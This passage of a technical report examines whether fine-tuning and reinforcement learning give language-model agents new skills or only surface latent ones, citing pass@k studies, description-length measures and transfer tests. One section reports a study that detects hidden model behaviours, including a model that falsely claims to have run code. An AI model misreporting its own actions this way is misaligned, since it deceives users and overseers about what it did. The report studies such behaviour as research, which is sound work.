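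A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the argument from small data. ArkTS is Huawei's programming language for phone and tablet apps. It resembles the widely used language TypeScript but forbids some of its looser constructions, and models have little public ArkTS code to learn from. The team trained GLM-4.7 on 924 ArkTS samples and asked it to build 168 apps. The share that compiled rose from 42.8% to 61.3%, and the share that also looked right when run rose from 31.5% to 44.1%. On Python, a similar number of samples had raised the same model's score by less than two points.

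So a small dataset produced the bigger gain in the language that pre-training had probably covered least. Before this training, most of GLM-4.7's compilation errors came from breaking rules specific to ArkTS, especially its ban on the catch-all type "any". These errors became much rarer afterward. GLM-4.7 may have learned the rules in pre-training without applying them by default. But it could also have learned them from a few hundred examples, because they are a short list of changes to a language it could already write. The amount of data a model needs depends on how much it has left to learn, which the number of examples doesn't measure.

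### Measuring what a model learns in bits

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, from January 2026, replaces the number of examples with an amount of information. Its starting point is how well the model predicts each answer before training on it. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, the loss is −log₂ p bits. An answer with a probability of one in eight costs 3 bits, and an answer the model is certain of costs nothing. The *excess description length*, or EDL, is

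EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_test,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the average loss of the finished model on new examples.

In a thought experiment, Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the answers one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, so that expected answers take few bits and surprising ones take many. After each answer, both train their copies identically. The first part of the formula is the length of Alice's full message. The second part is the length the message would have if she sent the same number of new answers using the final trained model. The difference, the EDL, is the information that the model has learned and can use on new questions. If the answers are random, the model learns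 nothing general, so the EDL is about zero.

Two invented tasks, adapted from the paper's toy models, show how this could distinguish surfacing a skill from teaching one. In the first, a model already knows eight ways of answering a type of question and only has to find out which one the user wants. Each way gives a different answer, so the first example takes 3 bits and identifies the right one. In the second, the model must learn 100 unrelated facts, each with eight possible answers. The questions come up at random, and the model remembers every answer after seeing it once. The table gives the expected results.

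| Examples | Surfacing: total bits | Per example | Teaching: total bits | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.015 | 179 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 300 | 0.30 |

By the end of training, the total is a hundred times larger for the teaching task than for the surfacing task, but after ten examples it is smaller, because learning ten facts out of a hundred hardly helps with new questions. The per-example figures only fall in the surfacing task, while in the teaching task they rise and then fall. The paper proposes these two patterns as signatures of elicitation and teaching, respectively.

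The best support for them comes from an experiment that the paper previews. Researchers took an arithmetic task that had shown the teaching pattern and taught the model the underlying skill beforehand in a different notation, so they knew the skill was present. The task then showed the elicitation pattern, and the model needed between a tenth and a hundredth as much information. *Bits That Count* (2026), which appears to be the full empirical study, reports the same contrast for arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, none of which is an agent task.

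The measure would be difficult to apply to trajectories. The paper recommends scoring only the answer, because models learn a format quickly and this can distort the early part of the curve. A trajectory has no single answer to score, and a score over all of its text could improve just because the model predicts the wording better, which is also a problem with AgentFounder's training loss. The measure also depends on the training method, and the paper works it out only for supervised fine-tuning, not for reinforcement learning.

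### Training only a few parameters

Researchers can also limit what a model can learn by letting training change only a few of its parameters. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands or tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of it.

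Success from training only 100 parameters is stronger evidence for latent skills than success from training on a small number of examples. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 200 bytes, so training can have added only about as much information as two sentences of text. Two sentences can still make a useful instruction, so the result limits how much the model could have lacked but doesn't show that it lacked nothing.

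Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned the idea into a test for behaviours that a model has but rarely shows. They trained a random fraction of the available parameters on examples of a behaviour and compared the result with that of training all the available parameters. For large models they used LoRA, which adds a small set of weights to the model and trains only those, and they chose the random fraction from those weights.

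Google's Gemma 3 27B sometimes writes as if in distress after several rounds of conversation. When Kane and colleagues trained it on examples of such replies, training 5% of the LoRA parameters produced the behaviour about as strongly as training all of them. As controls, they trained the same model to answer English questions in Greek and to mention birds in nearly every sentence, which each took at least 25%. The exact threshold for distress is uncertain, because it was 15–25% in an earlier experiment in the same paper. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was known to claim falsely that it had run code, and training 5% of its parameters recovered 64% of the full effect for that behaviour, but none of the effect for angry outbursts or for recommending hard drugs.

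Kane and colleagues did not test agent skills, and their controls were behaviours the model could already produce. A model that learns to reply in Greek after a hundred steps of training, for example, could presumably write Greek before. The test distinguishes what a model tends to do from what it seldom does, so it might well misclassify a skill that the model has but never uses as absent. They have also not established how often the test is wrong. Their results still bear on the agent experiments, because the difference between hidden and absent behaviours disappeared when they trained all the parameters. An ordinary fine-tuning run that succeeds with little data may therefore look much the same whether the skill was hidden or absent.

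### A short recipe for something new

Even if someone measured agent training in bits and found that a model had absorbed very few, the model could still have learned a new way of combining things it already knew. Suppose a coding model has twenty reliable moves, such as searching for a function, running a test and reading an error message. A repair routine that uses five moves in order is one of 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences, so specifying it takes less than 22 bits. A few trajectories can easily supply that much information, and afterwards the model may fix bugs that it never fixed before.

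By the measures above, this would count as elicitation, since the model needed almost no information. But a model can have every skill a routine requires without knowing the routine. Similarly, a cook who can chop, fry and braise can make an unfamiliar dish from half a page of instructions. The recipe can be short because the cook already knows the techniques, but the cook still has to learn the dish from it.

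Defenders of the activation account can reply that the moves are the hard part, and for many practical purposes they are right. If a routine is that short to describe, a developer or someone malicious could supply it with little effort. Whether the starting model already had the routine is a separate question, and testing it requires checking whether the model ever produces the right sequence in many unaided attempts.

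## Does reinforcement learning add skills or make existing ones reliable?

Reinforcement learning involves many unaided attempts because the model learns from its own runs. In the simplest version, each attempt earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. If this kind of training raises a model's score from zero, the model must already have succeeded occasionally, which favours the activation account. But this argument can fail when training includes easier tasks, partial credit or demonstrations, and many training runs include at least one of these.

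### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model attempts each task G times, and each attempt gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training increases as the average, over many tasks, of

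(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min(wᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ).

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in attempt i, and wᵢₜ is the current probability of token t divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. The clip limits how far one update can move the model. All tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so a sensible search in a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the mistake that followed it.

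Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds. The average reward is 0.125, the success gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so training pushes the model towards the success. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Every term in the sum has the advantage as a factor, so the group adds nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight succeed. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such cases "zero-variance prompts".

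A useful group therefore needs at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts is useful with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. With groups of eight, a model with a 0.1% success rate gets a useful group 0.8% of the time, and a model with a 2% success rate gets one 15% of the time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes training software agents with 64 attempts per task, which would raise these figures to 6% and 73%.

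If GRPO raises a model's measured success rate from zero when only success is rewarded, the model's true success rate on at least some training tasks must already have been above zero. The measured rate was zero because the model had too few attempts. This need not be true of any particular task, because learning from a few early successes may enable the model to do tasks that it could not do before.

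Before training, developers often remove tasks that the model seems unable to solve. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, they made 16 attempts at each software task and discarded 90% of the tasks that had no success. A task that the model solves 5% of the time would fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time, so this also removes some tasks that the model can solve. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no successful attempt and the model's relative performance. Weaker models have more of these problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show how much the problems harm training. Removing them reduces the compute needed for training, but it also means that the model mostly practises what it can already sometimes do.

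### Getting off zero with easier tasks

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, chose a task that the starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved. The model reads a list of connections in a star-shaped network, with ten branches of length ten, and has to give the path from the centre to the end of one branch. It answers in a single reply, so this is not an agent task, but the reward works the same way. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it correctly would succeed one time in ten, so the starting model evidently couldn't do even that reliably.

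Prakash and Buvanesh tried a variant of GRPO and three methods meant to help when rewards are rare. Two of these give credit to single steps, and the third encourages varied attempts in the hope that one succeeds. The success rate stayed at zero with all four. The step-by-step methods value a step by how much it changes the chance of success from that point on, so if no continuation succeeds, every step gets a value of zero. One of these methods uses a separate model to generate the continuations. Even when that model could solve about 65% or 85% of the tasks, the model in training still failed, and its replies often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

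They then mixed in an equal number of smaller networks, with five branches of length five, and the GRPO variant learned the original task without any change to the algorithm. A model trained only on the smaller networks went from solving none of the large ones to solving about 65%, without ever earning a reward on them.

Some of the easier tasks didn't help. When the added networks had only two branches, the model often checked two branches and gave up, even on networks with ten. When the branches had length two, it learned to look up the answer in the list and never learned to turn back from a wrong branch. A mixture of all four kinds of network worked, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance which tasks have the right difficulty.

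Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the model learned skills on the small networks, such as following a branch to its end and then turning back, and reused them on the large ones. It may also have become more accurate at each link, which would matter far more over ten links than over five. In either case, the model could have learned to solve the large networks without being able to solve any at the start. Agent training sets usually mix easy and hard tasks too, so a rise from zero on the hardest ones does not show that the starting model could occasionally do them.

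Demonstrations have a similar effect. If a developer first fine-tunes the model on successful trajectories from a stronger agent, reinforcement learning begins with successes that the original model might never have produced. Prakash and Buvanesh excluded this option to study reinforcement learning alone.

### Mathematics and code: the starting model catches up

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them far more attempts at each problem than a normal test allows. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually went ahead as attempts rose into the tens and hundreds. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

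In one experiment, they trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table gives its percentage scores on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier test.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
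| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, single-attempt success had more than doubled on both tests, while pass@256 had hardly moved. The five other algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried gave much the same result, with some slightly above the starting model at 256 attempts and some slightly below. This is what the reliability explanation predicts. (Some of the single-attempt gain may also come from better formatting, since the base models often gave unformatted replies.)

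The drop in pass@256 came with longer training. At 128 problems per step, the model goes through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times in 450 steps. Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt success rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only three on new problems. So the model may have lost some of its range because it trained too long on a small set.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but missed four that its starting model had solved. For two AIME problems, the researchers also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions.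 These were about as likely as the base model's own most probable solutions.

A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which is a serious problem when the measure is pass@1024. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting any given answer at least once in 1,024 tries, though real models don't guess evenly. Yue and colleagues therefore removed AIME problems that were easy to guess and read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved. Among the problems they could judge, they found sound reasoning in five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained one. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by chance, and the base models caught up with the trained ones there too.

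They found a different pattern when a model learned by imitating a stronger one. DeepSeek had trained a 7B model on long solutions written by its much larger R1 model, and the 7B model scored clearly higher than its starting model at every number of attempts. Imitation can thus supply solutions that the starting model would seldom or never find. This fits the earlier point that one cannot tell from the training method alone which account is right.

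### A reply: from no success in 128 attempts to nearly all

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, replied with a case in which reinforcement learning took a model far beyond its starting abilities. They based programming puzzles on a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The puzzles use a language they invented, so no model could have seen it in pre-training. In the family of puzzles they used, a program has to accept only tapes that contain a given sequence of colours.

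The starting model, the chat model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If that covers all 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times, and its average success rate was very probably below 0.03%. Ordinary GRPO with a reward only for complete success did not improve the model, as expected from the zero-advantage argument.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. Progress soon levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of attempts passing every test. They then continued training with rewards only for complete success, as before. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly until the model solved nearly every puzzle. Partial credit only had to make the model good enough to succeed occasionally, because with 768 attempts per step, even a 0.01% success rate would have produced a success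 about once in 13 steps.

This experiment refutes the general claim that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what it can do in any practical number of attempts. It does not overturn the measurements by Yue and colleagues, whose models could already solve more than two thirds of the Omni-MATH problems within 256 attempts and were rewarded only for correct final answers. Sun and colleagues say that training mainly sharpens existing skills when the problems are easier or the set-up is weaker. They also cite earlier work on a method called ProRL, which reported gains beyond the starting model on letter puzzles that the starting model had done poorly on.

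Yue and colleagues studied models that answered in a single turn, but they suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might give a model experiences it would never generate by itself.

### Counting attempts and rounds

Zhai and colleagues tested this possibility in April 2026 with a model that searches for information. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each attempt may use at most T rounds of interaction. They estimated it with the standard pass@k formula, using a separate set of attempts for each limit T. When T = 0, the model cannot use tools and the measure is ordinary pass@k. Raising k and T separately shows how much the model gains from repeated sampling and from further interaction.

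The test problems fell into three categories of 100. One was mathematics problems without any tool, and the other two were types of question from HotpotQA. *Comparison questions* are about two things named in the question, so the two searches are independent. *Bridge questions* require one search to find the subject of the next. For example, finding the nationality of a film's director requires first finding out who the director is. The search tool returned the best match from ten paragraphs, two of which were relevant.

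Zhai and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model. They trained one with GRPO, using groups of eight attempts and a reward only for a correct final answer. They trained the other to imitate expert trajectories that they built from HotpotQA's notes on where the evidence for each answer lies. Both copies trained on the same 200 problems, half comparison and half bridge questions, with no mathematics. The table shows how many test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. HotpotQA attempts had a limit of five rounds.

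| | Mathematics | Comparison | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84 | 82 | 77 |
| After reinforcement learning | 84 | 86 | 81 |
| Gained / lost | 3 / 3 | 5 / 1 | 5 / 1 |
| After imitation | 89 | 85 | 73 |
| Gained / lost | 5 / 0 | 5 / 2 | 3 / 7 |

On bridge questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored slightly lower than the starting model with one attempt (33.5% versus 36.3%), matched it at about four attempts, and led by four points at 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues contrast this widening gap with Yue and colleagues' mathematics results and conclude that reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges the agent's capability boundary" on tasks of this kind.

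### Is a gain of five problems an expansion?

Zhai and colleagues did not run a significance test on these gains and losses, so the p-values here were calculated for this report from their counts. If training made no difference, each problem whose outcome changed would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Six such problems would then split at least as unevenly as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time, which is far too often to rule out chance. Combining the comparison and bridge questions gives 10 gained and 2 lost, with a p-value of about 0.04. This is better evidence that something improved, but Zhai and colleagues claim a substantial expansion only for bridge questions, and combining the two categories after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

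The mathematics results show how much the set of solved problems can change without relevant training. After reinforcement learning on search questions, the model solved three new problems and failed three it had previously solved, leaving the total at 84. After imitation of search trajectories, it solved five new problems and lost none. That split is more lopsided than the one on bridge questions, even though looking up film directors is not a plausible way to learn mathematics.

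Problems that a model rarely solves can easily cause such changes by chance. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts. If there were a dozen such problems and training had no effect on them, about three would still appear to be gained and three lost. All of them are inside the capability boundary, even when all 64 attempts fail, because the boundary is defined by unlimited attempts.

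They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which simulates repeated experiments from the observed results. For each problem, they took the observed share of successes as the true rate and drew 64 new attempts at that rate. But a problem with no observed successes then has a rate of zero and can never be solved in the simulation, although this is the kind of problem in dispute. Even so, the ranges for bridge questions overlap, with 2 to 8 problems gained and 1 to 5 lost.

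The result also depends on when training stopped. At step 850 the trained model solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the starting model, and at step 1,000 it solved 81. A second version, with an added reward for finding new sets of paragraphs, gained four questions and lost three, although its training ended early because of a hardware conflict. The main version has only one complete run, so nobody knows how much its score would vary if the training were repeated.

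The gap can also widen when training only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 1%. With one attempt, the difference is less than one percentage point. With 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 6% before training and 47% after. With several thousand attempts, both models almost always succeed, and the gap closes again. Improved reliability therefore produces a widening gap whenever successes are rare and the experiment stops before the gap starts to close. Mathematics curves may converge sooner simply because the starting models succeed more often there.

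More varied output could also explain why the trained model was worse with one attempt and better with 64. On bridge questions, the trained model produced an average of 45.5 different search sequences per problem, compared with 40.1 for the starting model. Zhai and colleagues used only one temperature, and they list testing others among the most important remaining checks.

Scores on comparison questions suggest an interface error. With a limit of five rounds, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt success from 18.6% to 27.8%. But with a limit of two rounds, the starting model scored 31.6%, higher than the trained model at any limit. The starting model apparently did worse when it could keep searching, and lowering the limit helped it at least as much as 1,000 steps of training did.

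A correct answer doesn't always show that the model carried out the search. The starting model solved 67 of the 100 bridge questions at least once in 64 attempts, even when limited to one search. These questions should need two searches, so the model must have guessed, remembered the fact from pre-training, or found the paragraph with the answer by chance.

### What changed in the successful runs

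Zhai and colleagues examined the five bridge questions that only the trained model solved. On all five, the starting model made a sensible first search and found the name it needed, but then it asked the first question again in other words, made the next query too specific, or picked out the wrong name. The trained model's first search was nearly the same, but it then copied the right name directly into the next step.

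They describe the mechanism as *reweighting*. Training makes the model more likely to use strategies that it already had and that more often lead to a correct answer, "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set". They say this can extend what a model solves only if the starting model already uses the useful strategies occasionally. This is very close to the reliability explanation. What they call capability expansion is an increase in what the model solves within 64 attempts, which is useful but isn't evidence that the starting model lacked a strategy.

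They also tested whether the improvement came from the searches or from the reasoning about the results. They gave each model the search results from the other's successful runs and asked for an answer. The four combinations produced 10 to 12 correct answers out of about 80, and these differences are too small to show where the improvement came from.

The comparison between the two kinds of training is firmer. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the imitating model missed, while the imitating model solved one that the other missed. If each of these ten questions were equally likely to favor either model, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The two models trained on the same problems but had very different amounts of experience. Reinforcement learning generated about 16,000 attempts over 55 hours, while the imitating model went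 through 200 demonstrations three times in 12 minutes. The demonstrations also followed a fixed template, and after training on them the model produced about 15 different search sequences per problem, down from 40. The result counts against imitating a small set of uniform examples, but it doesn't contradict the finding by Yue and colleagues that imitating a much stronger model's varied solutions can help no matter how many attempts the model gets.

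### Larger agent studies

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents on a wider range of tasks. It measured pass@k before and after training for two sizes of Qwen3 and for two 8B models from other developers. The tasks included FrozenLake (a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole), programming over several turns, and the command-line jobs of Terminal-Bench. The trained models stayed ahead of their untrained versions as the number of attempts grew. This also held for two other algorithms that give more detailed feedback than plain GRPO.

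The contrast with mathematics therefore seems real, but long tasks can produce this contrast without any new skill. Gains at each step multiply over a task, as in the earlier five-step example, and the starting model's rare successes may not appear in the number of attempts that agent studies usually include.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports the opposite result for Qwen3-14B. Single-attempt success rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The collection concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. On a test of 30 problems, that drop would be a single problem, so it is weak support for such a general claim.

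*KARL* (2026) describes training agents for knowledge work, starting from GLM-4.5-Air, whose developers had already included agent trajectories in its mid-training. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the trained model's best of two attempts scored higher on average than the starting model's best of 16. *KARL* interprets this to mean that the trained model solves problems in two attempts that the starting model cannot solve in 16.

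Average success rates cannot show that training expanded the set of problems a model can solve. If training raised the success rate on every problem from 5% to 40%, the trained model would have a 64% chance of solving a problem at least once in two attempts, while the starting model would have a 56% chance in 16 attempts. The trained model would score higher with fewer attempts, even though the starting model could already solve every problem. Showing an expansion would require giving both models the same large number of attempts and comparing their results on each problem.

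*KARL* also compares results on individual problems before and after training. The developers removed every training problem that the starting model solved in all or none of 16 attempts, and the trained model later solved some of the problems that the starting model had failed every time. As with the small networks of Prakash and Buvanesh, training on easier problems helped with harder ones. But 16 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 17%, so the starting model may already have been able to solve many of these problems occasionally.

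## Does agent training carry over to new environments?

If agent training activates a general skill, the gain should persist when the wording changes slightly and should also appear in environments the training never covered. AgentTuning's held-out results gave this prediction mixed support, because ordinary chat data helped the two smaller models about as much as the full mixture did. Later studies tested the prediction more directly by renaming the commands in a familiar environment, or by training a model in one environment and testing it in several others.

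### Good results that stay in one place

*AgentRefine*, from January 2025, compared versions of Llama 3 8B trained on different collections of trajectories. One collection came from Agent-FLAN, the method that rewrites trajectories as conversations. Another came from AgentGym, a set of environments with recorded runs. A third consisted of new trajectories in invented environments. The tests were ALFWorld, BabyAI (finding objects in a grid of rooms), SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory), PDDL (planning games) and Jericho (long text games). The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with an asterisk where the training data covered the environment.

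| Model | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SciWorld | PDDL | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat model | 22.4 | 45.5 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Agent-FLAN data | 67.2* | 25.0 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AgentGym data | 61.9* | 47.3* | 18.9* | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Invented environments | 44.8 | 37.5 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 10.0 |

The model trained on Agent-FLAN data solved three times as many ALFWorld tasks as Meta's chat model, but it did no better in any other environment and much worse in BabyAI. The chat model is an imperfect baseline because the trained models started from the base version of Llama 3, so part of the gap may come from chat training they never received. Still, the model's gain on ALFWorld's household chores did not carry over to SciWorld, where many tasks also consist of finding and moving objects. In one SciWorld run, the goal included the location of a fork, the bedroom, but the model searched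 the kitchen and tried to go to a drawer and a countertop, which exist in ALFWorld but not in SciWorld.

Only 672 of the 34,440 Agent-FLAN samples came from ALFWorld, but a model trained without them solved 1.5% of ALFWorld tasks instead of 67.2%. Either the model learned almost nothing it could use in ALFWorld from the more than 33,000 other samples, or training on them failed to bring out what it knew.

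### Changing only the words

According to *AgentRefine*, such models memorise which action followed which observation in their training trajectories, instead of working out what to do from the task and the instructions. In one example, the Agent-FLAN model failed to adapt when only the order of ALFWorld's action descriptions in the prompt changed. A larger test reworded the commands, one change at a time, and altered the environment to match. The table gives success rates in percent.

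| ALFWorld test | Chat model | Agent-FLAN data | AgentGym data | Invented environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 22.4 | 67.2 | 61.9 | 44.8 |
| "clean X with Y" becomes "clean X using Y" (same for heating and cooling) | 23.1 | 21.6 | 29.1 | 50.0 |
| "go to" becomes "move to" | 24.6 | 51.4 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| "take X from Y" becomes "from Y take X" | 17.9 | 27.6 | 32.8 | 54.5 |
| No space between an item's name and number | 17.9 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 45.5 |
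| Original wording, no ALFWorld data in training | 22.4 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 44.8 |

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports an average fall of 25.6 points for the AgentGym model and 30.3 for the Agent-FLAN model on the same test. Its figures for these two models match the earlier ones to the decimal, so they are not independent confirmation. The averages also include the original score and the retrained model in the last row, which has nothing to do with wording. For the four rewordings alone, the average falls are 24.4 and 29.0 points, which hardly changes the conclusion.

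These are large losses for such small changes, but memorised wording cannot be all that the models learned. Adding the 672 ALFWorld samples raised the Agent-FLAN model's score from 1.5% to 67.2%, and its average under the four rewordings was 38.2%. A little over half of the gain therefore survived. The same calculation for the AgentGym model also gives a little over half. (These are rough estimates, because each test changed only one thing, and changing everything at once would probably do more damage.)

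When "with" became "using", the Agent-FLAN model's success rate fell by two thirds, but the average share of each task that it completed fell only from 80% to 59%. This suggests that the model could still find and carry things but failed at the step whose command had changed.

The model trained in invented environments lost no performance, but the test was easier for it because it had never trained in ALFWorld and had no memorised ALFWorld commands to unlearn. Performance was also fairly stable for Meta's chat model, which had no agent-specific training in this experiment.

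A fairer test renames the commands both before and after training. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for several models in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, replacing action names with synonyms or meaningless symbols but keeping the descriptions of what each action does. The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B before and after training on AgentGym trajectories.

| Environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
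|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 10.8 → 86.4 | 13.3 → 80.4 | 14.6 → 84.7 |
| SciWorld | 60.1 → 86.2 | 55.3 → 67.1 | 50.8 → 59.5 |
| ALFWorld | 46.0 → 51.0 | 47.0 → 36.5 | 52.0 → 37.5 |

When the interface was renamed, how much of the gain from agent training survived depended heavily on the environment. In WebShop nearly all of it survived, so the model had learned something about shopping there that did not depend on the names of the buttons. In SciWorld less than half survived. In ALFWorld the gain had been small, and with the renamed interface the trained model did worse than its starting model.

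AgentLM, the model from the AgentTuning experiment, was not as successful as Qwen3 in WebShop. When Gu and colleagues used synonyms, the 13B version's score fell from 61.2 to 4.4, while GPT-3.5's rose from 46.0 to 56.4. But on the knowledge graph task, AgentLM 70B kept most of its score when the query functions were renamed (25.0 and 28.3, down from 35.4), so it must have learned more there than the functions' names.

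Some of the failures look like pure habit. After "click" became "press" in WebShop, a trained agent went on writing "click", although the environment had told it that only "find" and "press" were valid. Untrained models almost never used the old names. To measure the habit, Gu and colleagues let an agent choose between the old name and a synonym that did exactly the same thing. Their measure of *interface reliance* is

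IR = exp[(1/K) Σₖ log((oldₖ + 1) / (newₖ + 1))],

where oldₖ and newₖ count the uses of each name in task k, and K is the number of tasks. A value of 1 means no preference. In ALFWorld, AgentLM scored 15.5 at 13B and 9.9 at 70B, while an untrained Qwen3-14B scored 1.2. In WebShop, where renaming had done the most damage to AgentLM, both sizes scored about 1. A preference for the old names may therefore not explain that collapse, although an agent that hardly uses either name also gets a value near 1.

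More training does not always make the habit worse. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the AgentTuning trajectories, its score on the database task at first rose under the original names and fell under the new ones. Later, the score under the new names recovered and the gap narrowed, though the recovery was weaker on the Linux command-line task.

### Reinforcement learning in one environment

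All of these models learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning might transfer better, because a model that practises on its own attempts does not have to copy anyone's wording. Xi, Guo and colleagues (March 2026) tested this in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* with the 3B and 7B chat versions of Qwen2.5. They trained a separate copy with GRPO in each of five environments and tested every copy in all five, averaging over eight attempts per task. The table gives the 7B scores, with the training environment on the left. SearchQA asks questions that require a search engine, and TextCraft is a text game about crafting items.

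| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

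The 7B copies gained between 15 and 65 points in the environment where they had trained (in bold), with an average of 41, but only 3.4 on average in the others. The 3B copies gained an average of 51 points where they had trained and 3.3 elsewhere. Some of the training clearly transferred, since 15 of the table's 20 scores in new environments went up, but the average gain there was about a twelfth of the gain in the training environment for the 7B model and a fifteenth for the 3B model.

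Individual results vary widely around the average. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the starting model pasted the shopper's entire request into the search box, while the model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details, a skill likely to help in both environments. But training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. That explanation cannot be complete, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

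*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports mostly losses in new environments. Its starting model, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored close to zero in both WebShop and SciWorld. Twenty steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop raised its success rate there to 34.4%. But even extensive reinforcement learning in SciWorld left its success rate there near zero, and only expert demonstrations raised it to 18.0%.

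The team then trained copies of these two partly trained models further, each in a single environment. The environments now included Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Of the 18 scores in other environments, 16 fell. After more training in WebShop, for example, the first model's success rate in ALFWorld dropped from 25.8% to 10.8%. Liu and colleagues had already trained their models in some of the test environments, so part of the loss probably came from new training overwriting what the models had recently learned. That may be why their results look worse than the small average gains in the Qwen2.5 study. Overwriting does not explain the drop in ALFWorld, however, because the first model had not trained there.

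### Does more varied training transfer better?

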